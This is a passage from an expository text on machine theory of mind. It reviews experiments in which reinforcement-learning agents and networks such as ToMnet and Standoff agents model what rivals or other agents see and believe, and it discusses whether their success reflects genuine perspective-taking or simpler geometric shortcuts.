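Here s is the state, a is the action, V is the value of the state and A is the advantage of the action. The last term is the largest advantage among the available actions a′. Suppose safe food lies a few cells ahead, and the network estimates the state's value at 990, the advantage of moving forward at 4 and the advantage of moving left at 1. The largest advantage is 4, so the Q-value is 990 + (4 − 4) = 990 for moving forward and 990 + (1 − 4) = 987 for moving left.

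The subtraction gives the two estimates separate meanings. It makes the bracket zero for the best action, so V equals that action's Q-value. Without it, the network could add 50 to the value and take 50 off every advantage without changing its Q-values. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the same formula, but adds that in practice people prefer a variant that makes training more stable, even though V no longer equals the best action's Q-value.

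This design came from work on video games, and nothing in it is specific to rivals or sight. If the trained agent represented what its rival saw, it must have learned to do so from the rewards.

### Judging what the dominant sees without having to move

The full task combines judging what the dominant can see with walking to the food. To study the judgement alone, the researchers removed the memory layer and trained the network by supervised learning on starting arrangements labelled with whether the dominant could see the food. The smaller of their two grids allowed 26,400 arrangements: 11 starting cells for the subordinate, 25 for the dominant, 24 remaining cells for the food and 4 directions. The researchers trained the network on 80% of the arrangements and tested it on the rest, averaging the results over 20 networks with different random starting weights.

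As the researchers had expected, the map helped. With allocentric input, accuracy was above 90% from the fourth epoch (one epoch is one pass through the training examples) and close to perfect by the twentieth. With egocentric input, accuracy was only about 83% by then.

A likely reason is that, with the egocentric picture, the network has to learn the same relation between dominant and food in many more positions. On the map, the dominant and the food always appear within the same 25 cells. In the egocentric picture, they shift up or down with the subordinate's row, so on an 11-row grid they can appear in any of 75 places.

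The repetition also makes the test on held-back arrangements easier than it sounds. On the map, the correct answer depends on the dominant and the food, and each combination of the two occurs once for every row in which the subordinate can start. If the researchers split the arrangements at random, nearly every held-back arrangement matched one in the training set except for the subordinate's position, so a network could have scored well by memorising the answer for each combination. The result shows that the allocentric network learned to ignore the subordinate's position, but it is weak evidence that the network learned a general rule about what a dominant can see.

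### Learning by trial and error

The order reversed with reinforcement learning. The researchers had to choose how to code actions as well as vision. An allocentric agent moves north, south, east or west, and an egocentric one moves forward, backward, left or right. The researchers trained agents with each of the four pairings of vision and action for 20 million steps and repeated the training from seven random starts.

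Only the agent with egocentric vision and egocentric actions did well. It was tested on every allowed starting arrangement, and it took safe food in 93.38% of cases and avoided watched food in 99.3%. The agent with allocentric vision and allocentric actions took safe food in 78.49% of cases and avoided watched food in 95.89%, and the agent with allocentric vision and egocentric actions had similar results. The agent with egocentric vision and allocentric actions took safe food in only 32.59% of cases.

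Labash and colleagues explain the result by how hard it is for each agent to work out which way to walk. An agent that sees food straight ahead and can choose "forward" needs no further calculation. If the same agent has to choose between compass directions, it also needs to know which way it is facing, which its egocentric view doesn't show. In principle it could keep track of this in memory, because it always starts facing east and turns with each move, but it evidently did not learn to do so in training. An agent with a map and egocentric actions must combine the direction it is facing with its own position and the food's to work out whether the food is ahead.

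This explanation works less well for the agent that had both a map and compass directions. If the food is to its north, it can go north whichever way it is facing. It still has to compare its own position with the food's, whereas an egocentric picture shows where the food is relative to the agent. Labash and colleagues also note that the food always started within the subordinate's view, which favours egocentric vision. They compare the task to walking towards a building you can see, where a map would probably complicate things.

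The first preprint, which has the same title as the later article, had reached the opposite conclusion, that agents learn perspective-taking more readily with a map. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) trained agents at three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, the dominant and the food stayed in place and only the dominant's direction varied, which left 44 starting arrangements. The food was safe when the dominant faced up or left and watched when it faced down or right, so the agent could use the four-digit direction code alone to decide whether to go for the food. Agents played nearly optimally with both kinds of vision.

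At the second level the food could start anywhere in the five-by-five area, and at the third the dominant could too. The egocentric agent failed both levels, but the allocentric agent took about 75% of safe food and avoided about 90% of watched food.

The difference between the two papers' results can be explained by how the agents moved. In the first preprint, agents could only move up, down, left and right on the grid, so the egocentric agent combined an egocentric view with grid-based movement, the pairing that came last in the later paper. For the pairings that both papers tested, the 2020 figures show the same order, with agents getting 78.49% of the safe food with a map and 32.59% without one. The later paper added egocentric actions, and agents that combined these with an egocentric view did best. Whether a map helps an agent pass this test therefore depends on how the agent moves,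 which has little to do with its rival's point of view.

These figures don't measure generalisation, because the researchers tested the agents on the same set of starting arrangements that training drew from. An episode lasts at most 100 steps, so 20 million steps make at least 200,000 episodes. On the smaller grid, an agent would have encountered each arrangement more than seven times on average.

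### What "the dominant sees the food" comes to on this grid

With no barriers and a field of view of 180 degrees, the dominant sees everything in the half of the room that it faces. Number the columns from west to east and the rows from south to north. The question of whether the dominant sees the food then comes down to one comparison for each direction. (This is an illustration worked out from the layout of the task, since the researchers do not write out a rule.)

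| Dominant faces | It sees the food if |
|---|---|
| North | the food's row number is at least the dominant's |
| South | the food's row number is at most the dominant's |
| East | the food's column number is at least the dominant's |
| West | the food's column number is at most the dominant's |

Suppose the dominant is in column 6, row 5, and the food is in column 8, row 3. If the dominant faces east, the agent compares the columns and stays away because 8 is more than 6. If the dominant faces north, the agent compares the rows and goes to eat because 3 is less than 5. An egocentric agent can make the same comparisons using positions relative to itself. For example, a dominant facing the agent sees anything that is closer to the agent than the dominant is.

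The table is based on the assumption that the dominant also sees along its own row or column. The dominant sees the food in 58% of arrangements with this assumption and 42% without it, so the even split in the reward calculation was a fair approximation.

In the debate about chimpanzees, critics have to suppose that the animals might be following some rule about visibility cues. In this simulated room, the whole rule fits in four lines. It compares coordinates, and its answer always matches the simulator's check of what the dominant sees, so an agent that followed it would never be wrong. No arrangement of the dominant and the food on this grid could therefore distinguish an agent that compares coordinates from one that represents its rival's view.

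If the dominant faced east and a wall stood between it and the food, the rule in the table would still count the food as watched, but the simulator would count it as hidden. An agent that had learned only that rule would pass up safe food, while one that tracked lines of sight would take it. Even the second agent might have no concept of its rival seeing anything.

Nobody has shown that the trained network computed this table. The best agent missed about 7% of the safe food, so it either followed a rougher rule or sometimes failed to act on a good one. But the task required at most this table.

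### Reading the layers with a linear probe

Labash and colleagues also looked inside the trained networks for information about whether the dominant saw the food. They used a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether a given fact can be read from it. The probe takes the activity of each unit in a layer, h₁, h₂ and so on, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

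w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The probe outputs "seen" if the total is above zero and "not seen" otherwise. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b on labelled examples and leaves the network unchanged. The probe can only weigh and add, so if it succeeds, the layer must already represent the fact fairly directly.

The researchers applied probes to eight stages of each network: the raw input, the output of the convolutional layer, that output with direction codes added, two ordinary layers, the memory layer, another ordinary layer and the final Q-values. In three of the four kinds of agent, the probes reliably predicted whether the dominant saw the food. Accuracy generally rose from the early stages to the memory layer and fell slightly near the output.

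One would expect this rise if the network combined the dominant's direction with the two positions, which a linear probe can't do on the raw input. Food in the north of the area is more likely to be watched when the dominant faces north and less likely when it faces south, but the probe gives each cell a single fixed weight, which can't be positive in one case and negative in the other. The slight fall at the end also makes sense, because the Q-values only have to rank the moves, and the best move may be the same whether or not anyone is watching.

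The article places the peak "around the last convolutional layer and the LSTM layer", but the network had only one convolutional layer, and the dominant's direction joined the data after that layer. The authors may have meant the ordinary layers that lead up to the LSTM.

The probes could read the relevant fact from most of the agents' networks, which shows that those agents did not just memorise a route for each arrangement. However, a network does not necessarily use everything a probe can read from it. The probes also can't distinguish "the dominant sees the food" from "the food is on the side the dominant faces". The two statements are either both true or both false in every arrangement, so a probe trained on one label is also a probe for the other.

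### The researchers' own verdict

Labash and colleagues write that their agents "used more simple cues to solve the task at hand". They explain that the subordinate did not need to reconstruct the dominant's view, because the only part of that view that affected its reward was whether it included the food. They say the agent instead learned how reward depends on where the food is relative to the dominant's position and angle, which they call a very low-level but concrete mechanism.

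Their claims became more cautious. In the 2019 preprint, they said that the agents passed tests that require perspective-taking, and in the 2020 article, they said that the tests require "some aspects" of it. Aru and Vicente, who updated their paper to include these results, say that the agent learned to behave as if it took account of what the dominant could see.

The researchers call the agents' performance "level 0", a new term they define as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". They use a separate term because children and chimpanzees pass tests of Level 1 perspective-taking without training on them, while the agents needed an enormous amount of practice at the same task.

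The label describes the training accurately, but it doesn't specify what the agent represents. One agent could reach level 0 by comparing coordinates, and another by building a full picture of its rival's view, if a harder task had forced it to. The researchers acknowledge that chimpanzees also have years of practice with real rivals. The important difference is that the apes' practice came from other situations and carried over to the test.

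Labash and colleagues anticipate the objection that their agents had learned a coordinate transformation, which converts positions from one frame of reference to another, rather than true perspective-taking. They reply that the parietal cortex and hippocampus of mammals also perform such transformations, which support basic perspective-taking in animals.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that understanding what others see involves no geometry. A chimpanzee must use some geometry to judge whether a barrier stands between its rival and a banana. But the reply shows at most that the agents had one ingredient of perspective-taking. An agent with a map can make the comparison in the table without taking the dominant's viewpoint.

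The researchers accept that they need harder experiments to separate coordinate transformations from other aspects of perspective-taking. They propose tasks that depend on what is in the rival's field of view, what it is attending to, and whether it saw the food earlier. Two years later, four members of the group were similarly critical of the wider field. Aru, Labash and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2022) that shortcuts can explain many reported findings of theory of mind in deep learning, because the tasks have been too narrow.

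### How far the task had moved from the chimpanzees' test

In the 2000 experiments, the subordinate chimpanzees chose between hidden food and visible food, while the simulated subordinate could only take or leave a single piece. This difference matters less for an agent than it might for an animal. Always taking the food or always leaving it would earn the agent nothing, so hunger or timidity can't explain its success. But the task also left out the barriers, including the transparent one used as a control. Because the dominant never moved to take the food, the agent also had no chance to learn how a rival acts on what it sees.

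The agent also learned from far less varied signals than an animal does, since it had only points for food and a small penalty for each step. Aru and Vicente describe how human infants come with biases that draw their attention to faces, eyes, hands and speech, which help them learn quickly about other people. Later, infants watch, imitate and play. The two researchers suggest giving artificial agents a built-in sensitivity to other agents. They also acknowledge that the chimpanzee task makes it hard to compare networks with brains, because humans don't naturally compete in this way and researchers can't easily record from the brains of awake chimpanzees.

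An earlier version of the simulation was closer to the original chimpanzee test. In his master's thesis, *Using Deep Reinforcement Learning to Solve Perspective-Taking Task* (2017), Labash put a four-cell wall in the room and let the dominant compete. The dominant searched until it saw the food, then took the shortest path to it. The subordinate earned 1000 points for food whether or not anyone was watching, and lost 100 points whenever it came within one or two steps of the dominant, depending on the experiment. What the dominant saw mattered to the subordinate because it affected how the dominant acted, as it does for an ape.

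This was much harder to learn. The networks had no memory layer, and Labash had to train them in stages. They first learned to find food alone, and did so almost perfectly, with a best average reward of 997.75 out of a possible 1000. Some then learned to race a dominant that did not punish them, while others went straight to one that punished them. In the final stage, the best average reward was 388.1, from a network that had skipped the race. The best networks in the two competitive stages found the food or finished with a positive reward in only about 40% of episodes.

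Labash then ran 12 test cases on 614 networks, keeping the dominant still to see what the subordinate's choice depended on. Eleven networks passed, and he looked most closely at the one that needed the fewest steps. In one pair of cases, the food lay in the same place. This agent took it when the dominant was out of sight behind the wall and couldn't see the food, but left it when the agent could see the dominant and the dominant could see the food.

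Other passes are less convincing. In several cases the agent kept repeating the same few moves in a loop. In the last case, which had no wall, it walked towards the watched food and wandered about beneath it without eating. This counted as a success because the right answer was to leave the food, but an agent stuck in a loop can leave food without responding to whether it is watched. In another case, the right answer is to take the food according to the thesis's description, but to explore according to its summary table. The agent avoided the food and moved in a loop, so it did neither convincingly.

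The eleven networks that passed may have come from as few as six of the 307 training runs, because each run produced two networks, one of them a slowly updated copy of the other. Labash also used the 12 cases to pick out the successful networks, so he would have needed new cases to check whether they had learned anything more general.

Labash's plans for future work included adding a memory and punishing the subordinate just for eating food in the dominant's view. The group adopted both in the task it published in 2019. With the new reward, the agent no longer had to learn about sight through the dominant's behaviour, because the simulator checked what the dominant could see and used that to set the reward for each meal.

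## Can a neural network predict that another agent will act on a false belief?

A neural network can learn to predict that an agent will return to where it last saw an object, even if the object has moved while out of the agent's sight. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network, ToMnet, to predict the behaviour of agents it observed in gridworlds. They argue that it learned that agents can hold false beliefs. Unlike the Tartu agents, which had to account only for what a rival could see at that moment, ToMnet had to account for changes an agent had missed. But simple geometry also determines what an agent can see in ToMnet's gridworld, so the network may represent beliefs, or it may have learned how far away a change has to be for an agent to carry on as before.

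### How ToMnet learns about an agent

ToMnet observes one agent at a time in the gridworld but does not act there itself. It receives the whole grid, including every wall and object, and every move the agent makes, but not the agent's policy, its rewards or any sign of how far the agent can see.

The training is supervised. Each example contains recordings of an agent's earlier episodes and the start of a new one, and the correct answer is what the agent did next. ToMnet has three parts:

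1. The character network reads each past episode separately, turns it into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total, called the character embedding, can hold whatever stays the same about the agent, such as which object it prefers.
2. The mental-state network reads the current episode so far, along with the character embedding. Its output, the mental-state embedding, can hold whatever is particular to this occasion, such as where the agent has been.
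3. The prediction network takes both embeddings and the current grid. It gives a probability for each of the agent's five possible moves (four directions and staying still), a probability that the agent will end up taking each object, and a map of where the agent will spend its time.

In symbols:

e_char = f(past episode 1) + f(past episode 2) + …

e_mental = g(current episode so far, e_char)

prediction = h(current grid, e_char, e_mental)

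Training adjusts f, g and h together. For the next move, the error is −log p, where p is the probability ToMnet gave to the move the agent made. The error is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 2.30 when p is 0.1. The researchers named the "mental-state network" for what they hoped it would do, but the training rewards anything that helps with prediction, whether or not it represents a belief.

ToMnet trains on examples from many different agents, without labels identifying which agent produced each one. Its weights therefore come to reflect what the agents have in common, while its embeddings reflect what is distinctive about each. Rabinowitz and colleagues call this meta-learning, or learning to learn, because ToMnet gets better at modeling a new agent accurately from a few observations.

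Their simplest experiment shows how this works. Each agent had a fixed probability of making each of the five moves and ignored its surroundings. In one population, most agents made the same move nearly every time, and in another they mixed their moves. Suppose the observer sees a new agent go left once. The best estimate of the probability that it will go left again is

(α + 1) / (5α + 1)

where α describes the population and is small if its members are creatures of habit. With α at 0.01 the estimate is 96%, and with α at 3 it is 25%, not much more than the 20% of a blind guess. ToMnet learned to come close to the best possible estimates for whichever population it had trained on, although nobody gave it the formula.

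Later experiments used agents with goals. If an agent took a long detour to reach an orange object in one episode, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the orange object again from anywhere on a new grid. If the agent took the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would take a nearby object again the next time.

The researchers also measured how much each part of ToMnet contributed. They used three kinds of trained agent: blind agents, agents with sight but no memory, and agents with both. The table gives the average error in predicting the next move of agents that were new to ToMnet. The last column converts each error into the typical probability that ToMnet gave to the right move. This conversion is not from the paper and assumes natural logarithms.

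| Version of ToMnet | Error | Typical probability of the right move |
|---|---|---|
| Neither embedding | 1.12 | 33% |
| Mental-state embedding only | 0.98 | 38% |
| Character embedding only | 0.86 | 42% |
| Both embeddings | 0.73 | 48% |
| Both, with the mental-state embeddings shuffled between agents | 1.20 | 30% |

Shuffling the mental-state embedding made ToMnet's predictions much worse, so ToMnet was using the embedding. A linear probe could not have shown this. But the embedding might have improved the predictions by recording the agent's route, without recording anything about the agent's beliefs.

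### Objects that move out of sight

For the false-belief experiments, the researchers built mazes on an 11-by-11 grid, each with four coloured objects, a subgoal and up to six walls. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the subgoal and 1 point for taking its preferred object. Taking any object ended the episode, so the agent did best by going to the subgoal first. It saw only a 5-by-5 window centred on itself, and it had an LSTM memory like the one in the Tartu agents.

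When the agent stepped on the subgoal, the four objects had a 0.1 probability of swapping places at random. The agent could see the swap only if it affected cells in its window. Because the agents had trained with these swaps, they could learn how rare they were. An agent that has seen its favourite object before reaching the subgoal does well to return to the same place, since the object will still be there at least nine times in ten. If the object has moved unseen, the agent acts on a belief that was reasonable but is now false.

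The researchers trained ToMnet on 40 of these agents and tested it on 40 new ones. The agents were less varied than 40 separately trained networks would be, because the researchers trained only ten networks for each group and made four agents with different preferences from each network. They did this by switching the object colours in the network's input, so that a network that had learned to prefer blue would go for pink. ToMnet saw four past episodes of each agent before making its predictions.

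The team then built a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test, the classic children's test in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is out of the room. The agent saw its preferred blue object, and the researchers made it walk away to the subgoal. There the objects either swapped or stayed put. By making the walk longer, the researchers could ensure that the agent would not see the swap. They measured how much a swap reduced the probability that the agent would turn back to the left, where it had seen the blue object:

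reduction = (P(left, no swap) − P(left, swap)) / P(left, no swap)

Here is one trial with an invented layout and probabilities. The agent is in a corridor with columns numbered 1 to 11, with a blue object in column 2 and a pink one in column 10. It sees the blue object and walks right to the subgoal in column 6, and the two objects swap places. The agent can't see the swap because its window covers only columns 4 to 8. If it would have gone left with probability 0.8 without the swap, it still goes left with probability 0.8, a reduction of 0%. After two steps left, it reaches column 4 and its window includes column 2. It sees the pink object where the blue one used to be and begins to search.

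If the subgoal is in column 4, the agent's window covers columns 2 to 6 at the moment of the swap, so the agent sees the blue object vanish. Its probability of going left might then fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

ToMnet receives the whole corridor as input in both versions, including the blue object's new position in column 10. The table shows what three kinds of observer would predict for the agent's next step.

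| The observer goes by | Subgoal in column 4 | Subgoal in column 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the blue object is now | Right | Right |
| What the agent has seen | Not back to the left | Left |
| A rule that changes more than two cells away have no effect | Not back to the left | Left |

In the actual test, agents were much less likely to turn back after a swap within their view, and swaps out of view made no difference. ToMnet predicted this pattern. It had therefore learned to distinguish what was on the grid from what would affect the agent, which an observer that goes by the blue object's current position cannot do. The test could not distinguish between the other two observers, because their predictions are the same in both columns.

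Rabinowitz and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on a scene they had built by hand. They ran the test agents through ordinary mazes and kept the episodes in which an agent had seen its preferred object on the way to the subgoal. For each one, they compared what the agent would do after a swap with what it would do without one. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, P and Q, with their average, M:

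D = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

D is 0 if the swap doesn't change the agent's action probabilities. If an agent would go left 80% of the time and right 20% without a swap, but left 20% and right 80% with one, D is about 0.19.

The agents' next moves often changed when the swap was within two cells and did not change when it was out of view. The effect ToMnet predicted also shrank with distance, but gradually, with no sharp cutoff. It predicted that some swaps would change the next moves of agents that could not have seen them. It also correctly predicted that an unseen swap would change where the agent went later, after the agent discovered that its object was missing.

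### Agents that see different amounts

In another version, the researchers trained ToMnet on agents whose windows ranged from three-by-three to nine-by-nine. ToMnet did not receive the size of an agent's window as input and had to infer it from the agent's past behaviour. The effect of distance was clearer in this version. ToMnet predicted that agents with wide windows would respond to swaps that agents with narrow windows would miss.

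An agent's next move is an imperfect guide to what it has seen. Agents with the narrowest windows responded more strongly to a swap in a neighbouring cell than agents with the widest, even though both could see it. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that an agent with a narrow window may lose sight of the object if it takes one wrong step, while an agent with a wide window can react a move later. An observer that learns only from next moves could mistake a slow response for a failure to see the swap.

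The last version of ToMnet predicted beliefs directly. The researchers had trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, as a probability for each of the 121 cells and one for the object being absent. They then trained ToMnet to predict these reports. At test time, ToMnet received only the agent's behavior. It learned that agents with narrow windows were more likely to report an object in its old place after a swap, although its predictions again blurred the edge of the agents' view.

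These predictions are easier to interpret than predictions of movement because they specify where the agent thinks the object is. But ToMnet learned to make them because the researchers supplied the right answers, which were the agents' own reports of their beliefs. Those reports came from an extra output attached to the memory that guided the agents' movements, and they had no influence on what the agents did. Rabinowitz and colleagues doubt that the method would scale to the real world, where an observer rarely has access to others' beliefs and could not predict their beliefs about everything.

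### Belief or distance?

An agent with a five-by-five window sees an object only if the object is no more than two cells away in any direction. "The agent sees the swap" and "the swap is within two cells" are therefore true in the same cases. The Tartu room had the same problem.

The most obvious shortcut for ToMnet would be to learn from its training examples that agents ignore distant swaps. To rule this out, the researchers trained another ToMnet on the same agents in mazes where swaps never happened. When they tested it on swaps, its predictions showed the same pattern. Its training included no swaps from which to learn such a rule, and no agents acting on beliefs that a swap had made false, so it had generalised to a new kind of case.

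The network could have produced much of the result simply by giving little weight to distant parts of the current grid. An agent's next step usually depends on what is near it and what it has already passed, so a network trained to predict that step may learn to do this. It would then make almost the same prediction whether or not distant objects had swapped. Because the main measures compare predictions with and without a swap, a network that ignored distant cells entirely would score perfectly on every swap the agent couldn't see.

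ToMnet predicted that unseen swaps would affect the agent later, so it did not ignore distant cells altogether. It had therefore also learned something about timing, such as that distant objects start to matter when the agent gets closer to them. With agents of different kinds, it also had to estimate how far each one could see and use that estimate in new mazes. This estimate is close to Whiten's intervening variable, but it may represent only the distance at which an agent reacts to things, not what the agent believes.

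Comparing uninformed and misinformed agents would be more revealing. Suppose one of each reaches the subgoal in column 6 just before the same distant swap. The misinformed agent came from the left and passed the blue object in column 2, while the uninformed agent came from below and has never seen it. The swap changes neither agent's next step, so a network that ignores distant changes would handle both correctly by the published measures. But the misinformed agent should head left, while the uninformed one should explore. To predict this difference, ToMnet would have to combine each agent's route with where the objects were at the time. It receives all the information it needs to do this, but the researchers analysed only episodes in which the agent had seen its preferred object.

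If ToMnet passed a false-belief test, a critic could still attribute its success to a rule about where each agent last saw an object. To follow that rule, ToMnet would need a record of that location that stayed the same when the object moved without the agent seeing it. Such a record would serve most of the functions of a belief in predicting where the agent will go.

Rabinowitz and colleagues call their network's design very straightforward and conclude that an understanding of others' mistaken representations "can arise simply by observing competent agents". Their results support the narrower claim that a network can learn, by watching agents, which changes in the world will affect the agents' behaviour and when.

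### Test cases unlike the training cases

ToMnet was tested on new agents, but they had learned in the same way as the training agents and acted in the same kind of maze. Two benchmarks from 2021, the Baby Intuitions Benchmark and AGENT, were more demanding. Both borrow a method from infant research and test whether a network gives odd actions higher surprise scores than sensible ones. Networks of ToMnet's type did poorly when the test scenes differed from those in training, which gives reason to doubt that they learn general principles about how agents behave. The scenes tested goals and preferences rather than false beliefs, so they don't directly challenge the Sally-Anne result.

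Later researchers have tried building the categories of belief and desire into the network. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians walking to one of 24 places, such as somewhere to eat or attend a class. Every place was open, but a pedestrian might believe that up to five were closed, and would then go somewhere else. The network first estimates what the pedestrian wants and which places they believe are open. A final part of the network uses only these estimates and the path so far to predict the destination.

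This network predicted fairly well for new combinations of false beliefs. Given the full path, it predicted the right destination 55.6% of the time for familiar combinations and 51.9% for new ones, compared with about 4% for random guessing. A comparison network was trained on the same labels for beliefs and desires but did not have to base its predictions on them. It was right only 43.6% of the time on the new combinations.

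But the network was not good at working out the pedestrian's beliefs. It correctly classified 76.1% of places as believed open or closed. Answering "open" every time would have done better, because the pedestrian always believed at least 19 of the 24 places (79%) were open. The F1 score for places believed closed is a fairer measure because it penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The network scored 33.3% on it, while always answering "open" would score zero.

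Doering and colleagues then removed the part that estimates beliefs and trained the network again. Its predictions of destinations changed by less than one percentage point on the standard tests. Removing the estimate of desires hurt the predictions much more. The network did use the belief estimate when it had one, even though it could predict well without it. When the researchers edited the estimate so that the pedestrian believed its destination was closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell.

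This is probably because an agent's path already shows much of where it is going. A pedestrian who wrongly believes that one café is closed starts walking towards another, and an observer can predict the destination from the path without knowing why the pedestrian took it. A network can therefore predict the behaviour of agents with false beliefs while learning little about those beliefs. The food competition test is harder because a subordinate with a head start has to choose before the dominant moves, when there is no path to observe.

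### Predictors that also have to act

ToMnet observes the whole environment but doesn't act in it, while a subordinate chimpanzee sees only part of the room and has to decide where to go. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggested that future work could limit the observer's view and place ToMnet inside an acting agent.

Sclar, Neubig and Bisk (2022), in *Symmetric Machine Theory of Mind*, built a simulated world called SymmToM in which every agent can move, see the others, speak and listen. They require that no agent has complete information and that agents need a theory of mind to do the task well. They point out that earlier systems mostly modelled others as passive observers or in fixed roles, such as speaker and listener.

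Agents that modelled what others knew did better than agents that did not, and *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) likewise describes SymmToM as a setting where gaining a theory of mind raises an agent's chance of success. But the agents that modelled others' knowledge did much worse than agents that received the others' true mental states. Those better results show that the information is useful and that a trained agent can act on it, so much of the difficulty must lie in inferring it from what the others do.

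Agents with equal abilities can still end up with unequal status. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) had 300 groups of six learning agents play a game of confrontation in random pairs. The groups settled into 248 different dominance hierarchies, none of them programmed. The feeding simulations, by contrast, fix in advance which agent is dominant and script its behavior.

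A similar gap to the one in SymmToM appears in recent work with language models, which are networks trained on text. Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *ToM2Vec*, used two copies of a language model as partners in games such as Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. One copy wrote out its reasoning before acting. The researchers took ten samples of its internal activity along the way and trained the other copy to predict them from its own view of the game. The training error was

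L = 1 − average cosine similarity

where the cosine similarity is 1 if a predicted list of numbers points in the same direction as the real one. The score in the game played no part in the training. When playing, the trained copy produced its ten predictions first and then used them in deciding what to do.

Untrained agents averaged 94.7 in Overcooked, and trained agents averaged 106.7. Agents that received their partner's actual intentions and next action averaged 117.7, so training closed about half of the gap between the untrained and best-informed agents. The comparison favors the best-informed agents, because they did not have to infer their partner's next action from its beliefs.

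Sivakumaran and colleagues also asked the agents questions about their partners, each with six possible answers. Trained agents correctly identified the partner's next action 64.0% of the time, what the partner was trying to do 62.3% of the time, and what the partner thought the agent was trying to do 52.3% of the time. Untrained agents scored 55.3%, 53.0% and 41.7%. The gains suggest that training taught the agents something about their partners' thinking as well as how to play better. But most of what they learned concerns a partner's plans, and cooks who can both see the kitchen have less reason to track false beliefs about where things are. The researchers report that the training also helps on Sally-Anne-style tests.

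A network may also learn to model its partners without separate training to do so. Hedayatian and colleagues studied this in *ToM4AI 2026*, a volume of workshop papers edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used reinforcement learning to train agents to play Overcooked with a range of partners, then paired them with strangers. Agents trained with the most varied set of partners did worse with strangers. Success depended more on how well an agent had learned to model its training partners from their actions than on how varied those partners were. The study used three training runs for each set of partners. It measured modelling only with familiar partners, so it does not show whether the agents could also model the strangers.

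In the same volume, Tomas Leroy-Stone's "Latent Theory of Mind in World Models" proposes building a model of other agents into a reinforcement-learning agent. A world model is a network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, so that an agent can practise in imagined episodes. Leroy-Stone would divide the world model's internal state into one part for the physical environment and another for a teammate. The agent could then imagine different kinds of teammate and practise with each. A later version, *Dreaming of Others* (2026), suggests testing the design on Overcooked with unfamiliar partners, but neither version reports results. The teammate part would learn mainly by predicting the teammate's next action, much as ToMnet did, so it could store the teammate's habits but not its beliefs.

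## Does a network trained on the test cope with rivals who hold other beliefs?

A network that has trained only against well-informed rivals usually fails against rivals that have missed something. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues showed this in *Standoff* (2024), using a gridworld version of the food competition test built at Vanderbilt University. Their networks chose correctly at least 97% of the time in the kinds of case they had trained on. In other kinds, they did well mainly when the correct choice happened to be the same size of food as in training.

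In Standoff, the learner competes with a rival for food, as in the Tartu room. As in ToMnet's mazes, food can move while the other agent isn't looking, so the rival may act on a false belief.

### Two treats and five boxes

The group first set out its plans in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2021), which reviews 21 tests of social understanding from research on children and animals. It warns that a task that looks like a test of theory of mind can be solvable from simple perceptual cues. Its detailed example is the food competition test, including the stricter version that Penn and Povinelli had proposed. *Experimental designs and facets of evidence for computational theory of mind* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2022) described the working environment.

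In the version used in 2024, the player and its opponent face each other across an eight-by-eight grid, with five boxes between them. A large treat and a small treat appear one after the other, and each goes into a box. One or two swaps may follow, in which a treat moves to an empty box or the two treats change places. The treats are briefly visible during each event and hidden otherwise. An opaque wall sometimes blocks the opponent's view, but the player sees every event and the wall itself.

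Each agent then goes to one box. The boxes are closer to the opponent, so it wins any box that both choose. Curtains hide the agents from each other as they move, which stops the player from waiting to see where its opponent goes.

The opponent is scripted. It goes to where it last saw the large treat, or the small one if it has never seen the large one. If it has seen neither, it goes to the nearest box. The player takes the subordinate's role, but also has to remember which box holds which treat. The chimpanzees could still see the food when they chose.

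### From ten attributes to 47,040 trials

Experiments with animals can include only a few kinds of trial, but a program can generate every combination of attributes its designers allow. Standoff does this with ten attributes. Three of them set how many placements the opponent sees, how many swaps occur, and how many of those swaps the opponent sees.

Another three are switches for unusual movements. The first makes the two treats change places in the first swap. The second holds back whichever treat comes second, small or large, until after the first swap, then puts it in the box the other treat has just left. The third makes the second swap move a treat into the box that the first swap emptied.

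The last four attributes specify which treat comes first, which treat moves first, which placement the opponent misses if it misses only one, and which swap it misses if it sees only one of two.

Some attributes apply only in certain cases. For example, a trial with no swaps can't have a first swap. The number of possible event orderings in the table follows from these conditions. There are always four possibilities for the placements: the opponent sees neither, only the first, only the second, or both.

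| Number of swaps | Placements seen | Which treat comes first | Swaps seen | Patterns of movement | Orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 224 |

Each total is the product of the numbers before it, excluding the first column, and the three totals add up to 296. The researchers then lengthened some events so that every trial lasted five time steps. This can be done in several ways, so the 296 orderings became 880. Varying which boxes the treats appear in brought the total to 47,040 trials, half with an opponent and half without.

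### Nine combinations of belief

By the end of a trial, the opponent may have a true belief, a false belief or no belief about where each of the two treats is, which gives nine combinations. The dominant chimpanzees in the 2001 experiments could likewise be informed, misinformed or uninformed, but here the opponent's belief state can differ between the two treats.

The best choice for the player follows from the opponent's rules:

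| Belief about the large treat | Belief about the small treat | Where the opponent goes | What the player should take |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Any | To the large treat | The small treat |
| False | Any | To where it last saw the large treat | The large treat |
| None | True | To the small treat | The large treat |
| None | False | To where it last saw the small treat | The large treat, unless it is now there |
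| None | None | To the nearest box | The large treat, unless it is there |

Michelson and colleagues write that most of the nine combinations have no single best size of treat. But under the rules they give for the opponent, only the combinations in the last two rows lack one. In the other seven, a player that knew which combination it faced and where the treats were could always choose correctly.

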